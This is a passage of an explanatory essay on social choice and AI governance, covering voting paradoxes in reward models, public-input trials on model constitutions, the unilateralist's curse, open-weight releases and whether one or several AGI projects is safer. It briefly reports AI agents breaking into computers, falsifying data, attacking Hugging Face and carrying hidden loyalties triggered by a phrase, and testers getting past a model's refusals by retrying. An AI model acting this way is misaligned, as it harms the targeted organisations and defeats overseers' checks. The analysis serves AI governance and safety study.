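A reward model scores answers from features they share, so it can't adjust one score without changing others. As a result, it can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Many developers also reduce each split among raters to a majority verdict before training, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous one. This changes the voting rule again, to one that counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins.

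To handle cycles, researchers have proposed letting the model vary its answers. In the three-bloc example, a method called a maximal lottery would give each option a one-third chance. Its counterpart in training, Nash learning from human feedback, also has the best possible guarantee against losses of average benefit when the developer has only anonymous comparisons. In the worst case, when raters' choices closely follow their preferences, the standard method does at least about twice as badly. Varying the answer suits a chatbot responding to a contested question, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether to release a dangerous model, which few people would want to leave to chance.

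Sen's point about information has also proved useful. Under certain assumptions, a developer who asks each rater for two comparisons instead of one can learn enough about the population to favour answers with broad appeal over those that please one group at another's expense.

### Votes throughout development

Bachmann and colleagues, who want collective decisions throughout the development of an AI system, match most of their decision points to a voting problem that mathematicians have already studied:

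| Decision | What people would express | Matching voting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow a use | minimum requirements | choosing a few measures, then taking the median of the proposed thresholds |
| Training data | the mix they want, and types to exclude | dividing a whole into shares |
| Labels for the data | the label that seems right | majority voting, or recording the spread of opinion |
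| Model architecture | limits on energy use, or a need for explanations | electing one winner, or letting groups veto some designs |
| Model constitution | values | electing a committee, with values as the candidates |
| Behaviour in use | principles and preferred sources | voting in advance, because voting on each answer is impractical |

The median seems especially useful for setting risk thresholds. Suppose five groups of equal size would accept a yearly risk of a serious accident of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.5% and the average is about 1.3%. If the last group exaggerates and says 50%, the average jumps to 10.3%, but the median stays at 0.5%. A threshold set at the median would still expose the most cautious group to fifty times the risk it would accept.

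Bachmann and colleagues also suggest testing whether public input makes a difference. A developer could run a system with and without people's stated preferences and compare the results. If people prefer the output produced without their input, something has gone wrong. They criticise Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in drafting a constitution with the public, for offering no such formal guarantees.

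Their framework doesn't specify who the stakeholders are in any particular case, and they know of no method for choosing measures and thresholds together. They have not tried it on a real system, and they accept that a democratic process may have bad results. Separate votes could also produce the discursive dilemma on a larger scale. Different majorities might vote for restricted training data, high accuracy and low cost, when no system could satisfy all three. Someone, probably the developer, would then have to decide which vote to disregard.

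### Ways round the theorems

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to offer only two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when people change their votes. A law that required a two-thirds vote for release would favor withholding release, but a society might want that, just as criminal courts presume innocence.

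Whoever chooses the two options can decide the result. In the 23-voter example, release beats limited release, limited release beats halt, and halt beats release, so an official could make any of the three win by removing the option that beats it before the vote.

A less drastic restriction is to require that preferences follow a scale, such as from most to least cautious. If everyone has a favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from that point, majority voting doesn't produce cycles. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the rankings in Condorcet's paradox are not single-peaked in any ordering of the options. In the example of the three blocs, the cycle arises because C ranks the middle option last. If C preferred limited release to full release, limited release would beat both alternatives.

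Deliberation might bring this about if it led the blocs to agree on what the question is about, even if they still disagreed on the answer. If C's members explained that they feared giving a few companies too much power, the others might propose a limited release with public oversight of who gets access, and C might rank that second. But discussion could also have the opposite effect. People who had been thinking only about caution might start to consider concentrated power as well, and a group that had agreed on one scale would then have two.

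Different groups could also have different models. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who disagree about restaurants and split up rather than make a minority eat somewhere it hates. Mishra likewise favours models for particular groups over one for everybody. This works well for tone, humour or advice about religion. But Conitzer and colleagues note that separate models could divide people unnecessarily, and that models with different goals might conflict. Separate models also would not protect bystanders from the dangers of a model that another group had chosen.

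Protected minimum rights limit what a majority can impose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximise total benefit while capping harm to any individual or group. Such a cap could have protected the students who needed Pell Grants.

Sen proved that no rule can accept every combination of preferences, respect unanimous ones, and protect individual rights by giving each of at least two people the final say over some private matter. His example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would otherwise like to read it himself. If each controls his own reading, only the lewd man reads the book, yet both would have preferred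 that only the prude read it. Mishra also applies this theorem to AI, inferring that no democratic method can respect every user's private preferences. But the conflict arises only because each man cares about what the other reads. A society can reasonably put rights ahead of such preferences, even when everyone shares them, though it would still have to agree on which rights to protect.

### When nobody disagrees

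Suppose a developer used a perfect rule to build a reward model that combined everyone's preferences fairly. Halpern and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained on it still might not behave as fairly as the reward model scores answers. Strong training can turn a small gap between two scores into a large difference in behaviour. The reward model also has to generalise from a limited number of people and answers to all the rest. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) studies this kind of generalisation mathematically and reports both encouraging results and new impossibility theorems.

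Even a perfect method of combining people's values would leave the technical part of alignment unsolved. A woman who trains an AI agent for her own use has nobody else's values to take into account, so she has no voting cycles to resolve. She still can't be sure that the agent will do what she wants when she isn't watching, and she has only the same unreliable tests that developers use.

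## What have trials of public input changed in AI systems?

Since 2022, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked members of the public how their products should behave. Such a trial can succeed by satisfying participants, changing how a model behaves, or making serious harm less likely. A politer chatbot would please the people who asked for it, but the same model could still break into a company's computers when working as an agent.

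The trials also differ in how much power they gave participants. The Democracy Levels of Ovadya and colleagues measure this on a scale inspired by the one for self-driving cars, where control passes in steps from the driver to the car. Here it passes from a company or government to a public process. Suppose the decision is how far a chatbot may go in persuading people:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
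| L0 | The company writes the rules alone. |
| L1 | The public makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes. |
| L2 | The public writes the rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure it fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | The public's rules bind the company, as long as they are feasible and within the remit. |
| L4 | A binding process also starts automatically in certain circumstances, such as before a new model goes into use. |
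| L5 | The public also controls when and how these processes run, through a system of checks and balances. |

A company can be at L2 for releasing models and at L4 for its model constitution. Ovadya and colleagues don't assume that a higher level is always better. They also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can bind itself, and whether outsiders trust the process. If participants have misunderstood the question, treating their answer as advice is safer than making it a binding rule.

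### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans draft a model constitution, and then trained a model on it. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues say they believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not track race. The organisers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, so this may have excluded much of the public.

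Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how participants used an online platform called Polis to help pick rules for an AI chatbot. They voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They did not discuss the statements with each other. The organisers supplied 21 examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

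The organisers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution alone could not enable the model to report anything. That was probably true of a 2023 chatbot, but the organisers' view of what was feasible still limited what the public could ask for.

To choose among the remaining statements, an algorithm sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement s received a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the two groups' levels of agreement:

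$$GAC(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid A,s)\times P(\text{agree}\mid B,s)$$

A statement that 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with has the support of about 83% of voters but scores only 0.57. A statement that 86% of each group agree with scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would get in. The organisers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they covered 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They thought training was more likely to work with a text of similar length and density.

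*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this, since a large group cannot outvote a smaller one that strongly disagrees. But it protects only the groups the algorithm finds. If people with a rare illness made up 5% of each group, they could all reject a statement that everyone else supported, and it would still score 0.90. The method also excludes statements that divide the two groups, so the constitution leaves out the most contested questions.

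Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

Huang and colleagues found roughly a 50% overlap in ideas between the public's document and Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and described good behaviour more often than bad. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes the same figure as a 50% divergence. That is also accurate, but the difference consists largely of points that one document includes and the other omits. Anthropic's staff are unlikely to have opposed accessibility, for example.

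### What the public constitution did to the model

In constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of answers against a written principle, and training steers it towards the answer that fits better. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. The two models had almost the same abilities:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
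|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm-related score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last row is the closest the experiment came to measuring safety, but it is unclear which constitution the result favours. The paper's text calls it a score for harmlessness, which would favour Anthropic's constitution, but its table calls it harmfulness, which would favour the public's. The 22-point difference was only just statistically significant. On the usual formula for such scores, it means that raters would pick the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time.

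The two models differed most clearly in social bias. The researchers tested whether the models would rely on stereotypes when questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better. The result is good evidence that changing a constitution can change a model, but much weaker evidence that the public's involvement helped, because Anthropic's employees could have written the same principles and the researchers trained only one model on each text.

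The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer. Although its constitution drew on public input, the public's model matched Americans' opinions on political questions slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often, probably because of its principles about impartiality.

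Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Participants also never decided what the model should do when two of their principles conflict, which left that decision to the model.

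Anthropic kept the final say in its public constitution experiment. Ovadya and colleagues class the experiment as arguably L1, and say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's text. Anthropic trained a research model on the public constitution, and later used one of the public's clauses in training a model it released.

### OpenAI and the Model Spec

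OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also launched in 2023, paid outside teams to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, reports that OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams built prototypes and had no authority over OpenAI's models. She thinks a company of OpenAI's reach could have supported far more.

OpenAI later collected opinions itself. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). That August, it published a fuller study, *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the US, and everyone had to be able to read English.

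Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness but lower on political content, sexual content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI concludes that people largely agree with the Model Spec, but the 80% figure depends on how its model interpreted the text. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, which could have made the agreement look stronger.

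OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher could not read the answers of millions of people.

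OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some of the proposals, including a change to the guidance on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). They held back others, on tailored political content and erotica, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). OpenAI feared that permissive rules could allow mass manipulation. Participants had judged one answer at a time, and an answer that seems harmless in a single conversation might be harmful if a campaign used it to target millions of voters.

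This was a reasonable safety argument, so giving the participants binding power could have made the rules riskier. But OpenAI could have explained the danger to them and asked again. It did not check even the final proposals with them, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes the public proposes to the higher-ranking rules in its Model Spec, so participants had the least influence on the rules OpenAI considers most important. OpenAI's process is also L1 by the standard that Ovadya and colleagues apply to Anthropic.

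In January 2026, OpenAI researchers used more answers from the same participants to build a tool for comparing models. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these answers into lists of what a good response to each prompt should do and avoid. For a manager who asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, the criteria included warning him about the legal risks and challenging his stereotypes. The researchers then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh responses to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the response that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

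OpenAI's recent models generally met about two of the four main criteria on each list. A version of GPT-5 that more often complied with harmful requests scored lowest, which suggests that the participants' wishes and ordinary safety rules usually agree. The researchers present the scores as a diagnostic tool and did not use them to change a model. They warn that a higher score isn't always better, because some criteria could conflict with safety.

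### Meta's forums and the Habermas Machine

Participants in Meta's Community Forums talked to each other, unlike Polis users. Landemore reports that the first forum, in 2022, had nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries meet in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Meta ran that forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Meta held two more forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people. The questions included whether chatbots should be open about what they are doing and how long companies should keep users' data.

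Landemore thinks the forums proved that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she doesn't name any change to a model that resulted from them. Ovadya and colleagues place the forums at L1, because they only inform Meta's policies and products. Meta does let an outside body, its Oversight Board, make binding decisions about individual social media posts, which counts as L4, though the board was never meant to be representative of the public.

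Organising small-group discussions for thousands of people is expensive, partly because someone has to help each group reach a conclusion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI could do that job. They call their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule and shows the group the winners. The members criticise the statement they like best, and the system revises it.

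British participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage is modest, but an AI can mediate thousands of groups at once. The experiment measured people's satisfaction with a statement and their agreement with each other, and was not designed to change how any AI model behaves.

An AI mediator also depends on the technical part of alignment. If it slanted its summaries, members could reject a statement that misrepresented them but might not notice a subtle omission. Landemore, who wants AI systems to help run a worldwide consultation, cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. Some of the models were more secular or more individualist than any of those societies, and they tended to understate how much moral views vary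 around the world.

### Larger samples in 2026

Anthropic has since consulted far more people than in 2023, but they have had less influence on what its models do. In one week, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope for. In June 2026, it published a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov had carried out the previous winter (Anthropic, 2026). The survey was about fifty times the size of the 2023 experiment and included people who don't use AI. But respondents chose from lists of hopes, fears and policies rather than writing rules, and the report mentions no resulting change to a model.

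Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Trust was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. These results support the complaint that companies have too much power, but they don't show that people would rather decide for themselves.

Anthropic didn't repeat the 2023 experiment when it rewrote its constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers, but no representative sample of the public had a credited part in writing it. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in work like its 2025 study, but it has not published a binding version.

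### Do the labs consult without giving up power?

In every trial, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, and no company had to accept a result it disliked. Yet OpenAI says that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and Anthropic says that companies alone should not set AI's direction.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that Anthropic's newer constitution is harder to defend because the company had shown in 2023 that public participation was feasible and led to different results, then ignored that experiment in the 79-page document. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and he praises the document as thoughtful and transparent, but he argues that publishing rules doesn't make a company accountable to the people they affect. He also points out that the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access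 models but not all of its specialised ones, and that models for the US military might not be trained on it. A public vote on the constitution might therefore not affect some of the most consequential uses of AI.

Landemore likewise thinks the labs lack the will to use methods they have already tested. Judging by these trials, she is largely right. A company could reach L2 without much difficulty by letting a public process write some of its rules and fixing in advance the grounds on which it may veto them. People could then challenge its reasons for each veto.

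It is less clear whether any of these processes was good enough to bind a company. The 2023 participants had no briefing from specialists and no discussion, and OpenAI's participants never considered how a rule would work across millions of conversations. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving to higher levels when a process has such weaknesses. But companies can't fairly cite these weaknesses as a permanent reason for keeping control, because they designed the processes and could pay for better ones.

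### What the trials did not test

The trials provide some evidence about satisfaction and behaviour, but almost none about serious harm:

| Trial | Were people satisfied? | Did a model behave differently? | Did serious harm become less likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Raters found the two models about equally helpful | Yes, in a research model | Not tested |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants | The written rules changed; no test of a retrained model | Not tested |
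| CoVal | The criteria predicted people's preferences moderately well | The researchers compared existing models | Not tested |
| Habermas Machine | People slightly preferred its statements | Not its purpose | Not tested |
| Anthropic's 2026 survey | It measured trust in institutions and opinions about AI | No change reported | It asked about fears, not actual risk |

None of these trials examined whether public input makes misalignment less likely or reduces the risk of catastrophe. Most covered a chatbot's manners, its opinions and the topics it should refuse to discuss. The public has a strong claim to be heard on such matters, and chatbots were the main use of AI when the first trials took place. But a model that gives impartial answers about politics may still falsify data when it works unsupervised.

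The subject may also be less on people's minds. Americans in Anthropic's survey were generally more worried about people misusing AI, for example for crime or surveillance, than about AI "going rogue". If a company asked an open question about how its chatbot should behave, it would probably hear little about agents that get round their restrictions unless it explained the problem first.

Researchers could test whether public input makes AI agents safer. They could ask a citizens' assembly to write rules for agents, such as when an agent may use a password it happens to find, then train one model on those rules and another on the company's. Both models would then face simulated tasks designed to elicit rule-breaking. If the model trained on the assembly's rules broke the rules less often, that would be the first experimental evidence that public input can make an agent safer. It would still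 be weak evidence about real use if either model could detect that the tasks were tests.

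## Is AI safer under one controller or many?

The companies that consulted the public could not make decisions for their rivals, and the same limit applies to releasing models. If four frontier developers judge a kind of model too dangerous to release, a fifth can still release one. Putting a single body in charge of all AI development would remove that risk, but there would be no rival to notice the body's mistakes or resist it if it abused its power.

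### The most optimistic developer decides

When any one of several people can take a step that would affect everyone, the most optimistic person decides for all of them. Even if each honestly tries to judge whether the step would do more good than harm, some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it, and one person is enough to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

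In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the unilateralist's curse arises even though everyone wants the common good and is as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it. They describe the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, because the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group.

Suppose a model is dangerous, n developers could each release it, and each has an independent probability q of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one of them releases it is

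$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If q is 5%, a single developer makes this mistake 5% of the time. At least one of five makes it 23% of the time, and at least one of twenty 64% of the time. If five developers instead agree to follow a majority vote, the mistake happens only when at least three of them are wrong, which is about 0.1% of the time.

Requiring everyone to agree causes the opposite error, blocking safe models, because the most pessimistic person decides. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution the others support. If a model is safe and each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, requiring unanimity blocks it 23% of the time.

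The best rule depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose five developers consider one dangerous model and one safe one, and that releasing the dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as releasing the safe one would do good. The last column gives the average loss in multiples of that good:

| Rule | Dangerous model released | Safe model blocked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
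| Any one of five may release | 23% | almost never | 22.4 |
| One controller decides | 5% | 5% | 5.0 |
| Three of five must agree | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.12 |
| Four of five must agree | 0.003% | 2.3% | 0.03 |
| All five must agree | almost never | 23% | 0.23 |

One controller does much better than five developers acting separately, but far worse than five deciding together. The curse is therefore a stronger reason to make developers decide jointly than to have a single developer. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point with a deliberately arbitrary rule, under which the tallest member of the group decides for everyone. This rule would lift the curse, but it would not protect against that person's errors.

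Voting would lose this advantage if all five developers relied on the same test and were always wrong together. Every rule in the table would then produce each kind of error 5% of the time.

### Restraint without a vote

Developers could also avoid the unilateralist's curse by each being more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues model a case in which the true value of a step varies around zero, and people's estimates of it contain errors of about the same size. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If one other person could also act, she should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and if three others could, only if it is above one standard deviation. A developer that thinks a release is slightly beneficial should therefore ask why nobody else has gone ahead.

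Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back their own research. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar in 1975 produced guidelines. But this approach works only if everyone who could act cooperates, and one laboratory that was optimistic about the risks could have ended the moratorium.

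There is also a case for letting people act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, though successes may be easier to remember. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. The objection seems strong for whistleblowers but weaker for dangerous AI models, because a good average record matters less when one failure could be catastrophic.

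Ellsberg's case also raises the question of who should vote, since many people outside the government might have wanted him to publish. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to those able to act can be skewed, because people who opposed an action may never have acquired the means to take it. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who decided years ago that building such models was a mistake, as well as everyone a release might harm. So even a joint decision by all developers would lean towards release.

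### Weights that nobody can recall

A mistaken release does more damage if nobody can undo it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer then permanently loses these options, and that people with the weights can often undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

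Open models trail the best closed ones, so keeping a dangerous capability closed delays its spread. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first months of 2026. For hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

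*How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could fall nine months behind. The United States has tightened access to advanced chips, and American developers have made their models' outputs harder to use for training new ones.

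Even nine months is a short time for hospitals and power companies to repair old software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and if open models' lag in hacking ability stayed at six to seven months, one would match it by March or April 2027. AISI warns that past lags don't show whether open models will repeat the large recent jumps in hacking ability. But open models can already do damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

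The lag also means that more developers can release a given kind of model as time passes, so the original developer's caution delays the danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose one company can build the model this year, five next year and twenty the year after. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one makes this mistake rises from 5% to 23% and then to 64%.

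Open models have advantages, some of which matter for safety. AISI mentions that people can run them without sending data to a company, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models can also help people whose requests closed models refuse. According to a Japanese article, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Hugging Face asked closed models for help defending itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open GLM model instead. If one body had controlled every model and made the same mistake, Hugging Face would have had no other model to use.

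A regulator that covered only closed models would leave this part of the curse in place. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models has so far covered only closed ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Why developers race

Well-meaning developers can release a dangerous model through misjudgement. Competition also gives them a reason to take risks. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100 units of profit, and each must decide whether to spend three more months on testing. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one skips the extra testing, it gets to market first and takes 80. Each developer that skips also adds 10 to each company's expected losses from accidents.

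If both companies test, each earns 50. If one skips alone, it earns 70 and its rival earns 10. If both skip, each earns 30. Each company earns more by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 30 instead of the 50 they would have earned if both had tested. A law that required both to test would make both richer and protect bystanders, whose losses aren't included in these figures.

Competition can improve safety if customers can tell which model is safer, because the developer that tests may then win more of the market. In the example, if a developer that skipped the tests while its rival ran them won only 55 units of the market, it would earn 45 after losses from accidents, which is less than it would earn by testing. But customers can rarely judge alignment for themselves, and published test scores are an unreliable guide.

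### The case for and against a single Western project

A government could end the race between Western companies by merging their work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares this with leaving several projects in competition.

They find that a single project would face less pressure to race Western rivals, though its own teams might still compete with each other. This advantage would be smaller if the alternative were several well-regulated projects rather than unregulated competition.

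The effect of a single Western project on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches humans and AI that far surpasses them. But a single project might move more slowly because of bureaucracy. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the project as a way of beating China, they would find it harder to pause, even with a large lead.

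A single project would have fewer security systems to attack and could spend more on each. This matters because a thief needs only one copy of a dangerous model's weights. If each of five projects independently had a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, there would be a 41% chance of at least one theft. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 41%. But Forethought points out that a single project would be a more tempting target, so attackers would try harder and perhaps sooner. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. The government could instead require strong security from every company, and Forethought sees no reason in principle why this couldn't work.

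The strongest argument against a single project is the power it would have. With no competitor, it would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems widely or cheaply, so the rest of society would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies could. The law could require it to sell access and submit to outside checks, but its controllers might later reverse the policy of selling access. Competing companies sell their best products even without such a policy, because they would otherwise lose customers.

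Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse, mainly because of this concentration of power, but it is very uncertain. It thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Its conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. It doubts that the risks from misalignment or the spread of dangerous technology outweigh those from concentrated power, but it hasn't modelled the trade-off.

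Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. A coup by a project's leaders requires AI systems that obey them. If nobody can make such systems obey, the danger depends less on the leaders' intentions and more on how likely anyone is to build a dangerous system at all.

### More projects, more chances of failure

One objection to having several projects is that each additional project adds to the chance that someone builds a misaligned model, and one such model could be enough for a catastrophe. If each project independently had a 5% chance of building one, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one of five projects did.

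That figure is probably too high, because developers use similar training methods, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the shared methods fail for everyone, and a further 2% chance that each project makes a fatal mistake of its own. A single project then has about a 5% chance of failure, and five projects have about 12%. The objection still holds but is about half as strong.

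Merging AI projects doesn't necessarily reduce the number of models trained, since a single project with five companies' computers could train just as many. The risk depends on how many dangerous systems people build and how carefully they check each one. A monopoly might build fewer because no competitor would be pushing it to hurry, but a limit on the number of large training runs could achieve the same reduction while leaving the companies separate.

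Having several AI projects could help if one of them failed, because a rival's models might help find the fault or repair the damage, provided they didn't have the same fault.

### Coups, and what rivals can detect

People who try to seize power usually need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems might do much of these people's work without refusing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case, which it describes as speculative, in which the first project to build AGI rapidly develops far more powerful systems and becomes a world government in practice. A private company would be less likely than a state to get that far, because its government could monitor it and take control, while a government project would have no such authority above it.

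Forethought argues that a single project would make a coup easier. Its leaders could keep the most advanced systems for themselves, and fewer independent centres of power would remain to oppose them. They could also more easily give their models a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group, because fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose it.

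The formula behind the unilateralist's curse also shows how having more rivals can benefit the public. If four rivals each had an independent 20% chance of discovering a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one would discover it is 59%. More rivals would also raise more false alarms, but investigators can look into an accusation and dismiss it, while the release of a model's weights is irreversible.

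But rivals can detect only some kinds of abuse. They can buy access to a competitor's product and test it, and they may hear things from people who change jobs. They usually can't examine models a company keeps for itself, such as the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Outside testers would also probably miss a secret loyalty that appears only in response to a particular phrase or event. Companies that depend on the same government for contracts may hesitate to accuse it.

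### Several developers under one regulator

A regulator with legal powers could inspect internal models, which rivals cannot. Forethought suggests keeping several separate projects but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable model.

Suppose five developers can each ask to release the same dangerous kind of model, and a regulator makes one decision that covers them all. If each developer and the regulator has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the model safe, it is released only when at least one developer and the regulator both make that mistake, which happens about 1.1% of the time. That is more often than under a majority vote of the developers, but less often than under a single controller. If the regulator relied entirely on the developers' tests, it would tend to make the same mistakes they do, and the risk could rise to as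 much as 5%. The regulator would therefore need its own tests and staff.

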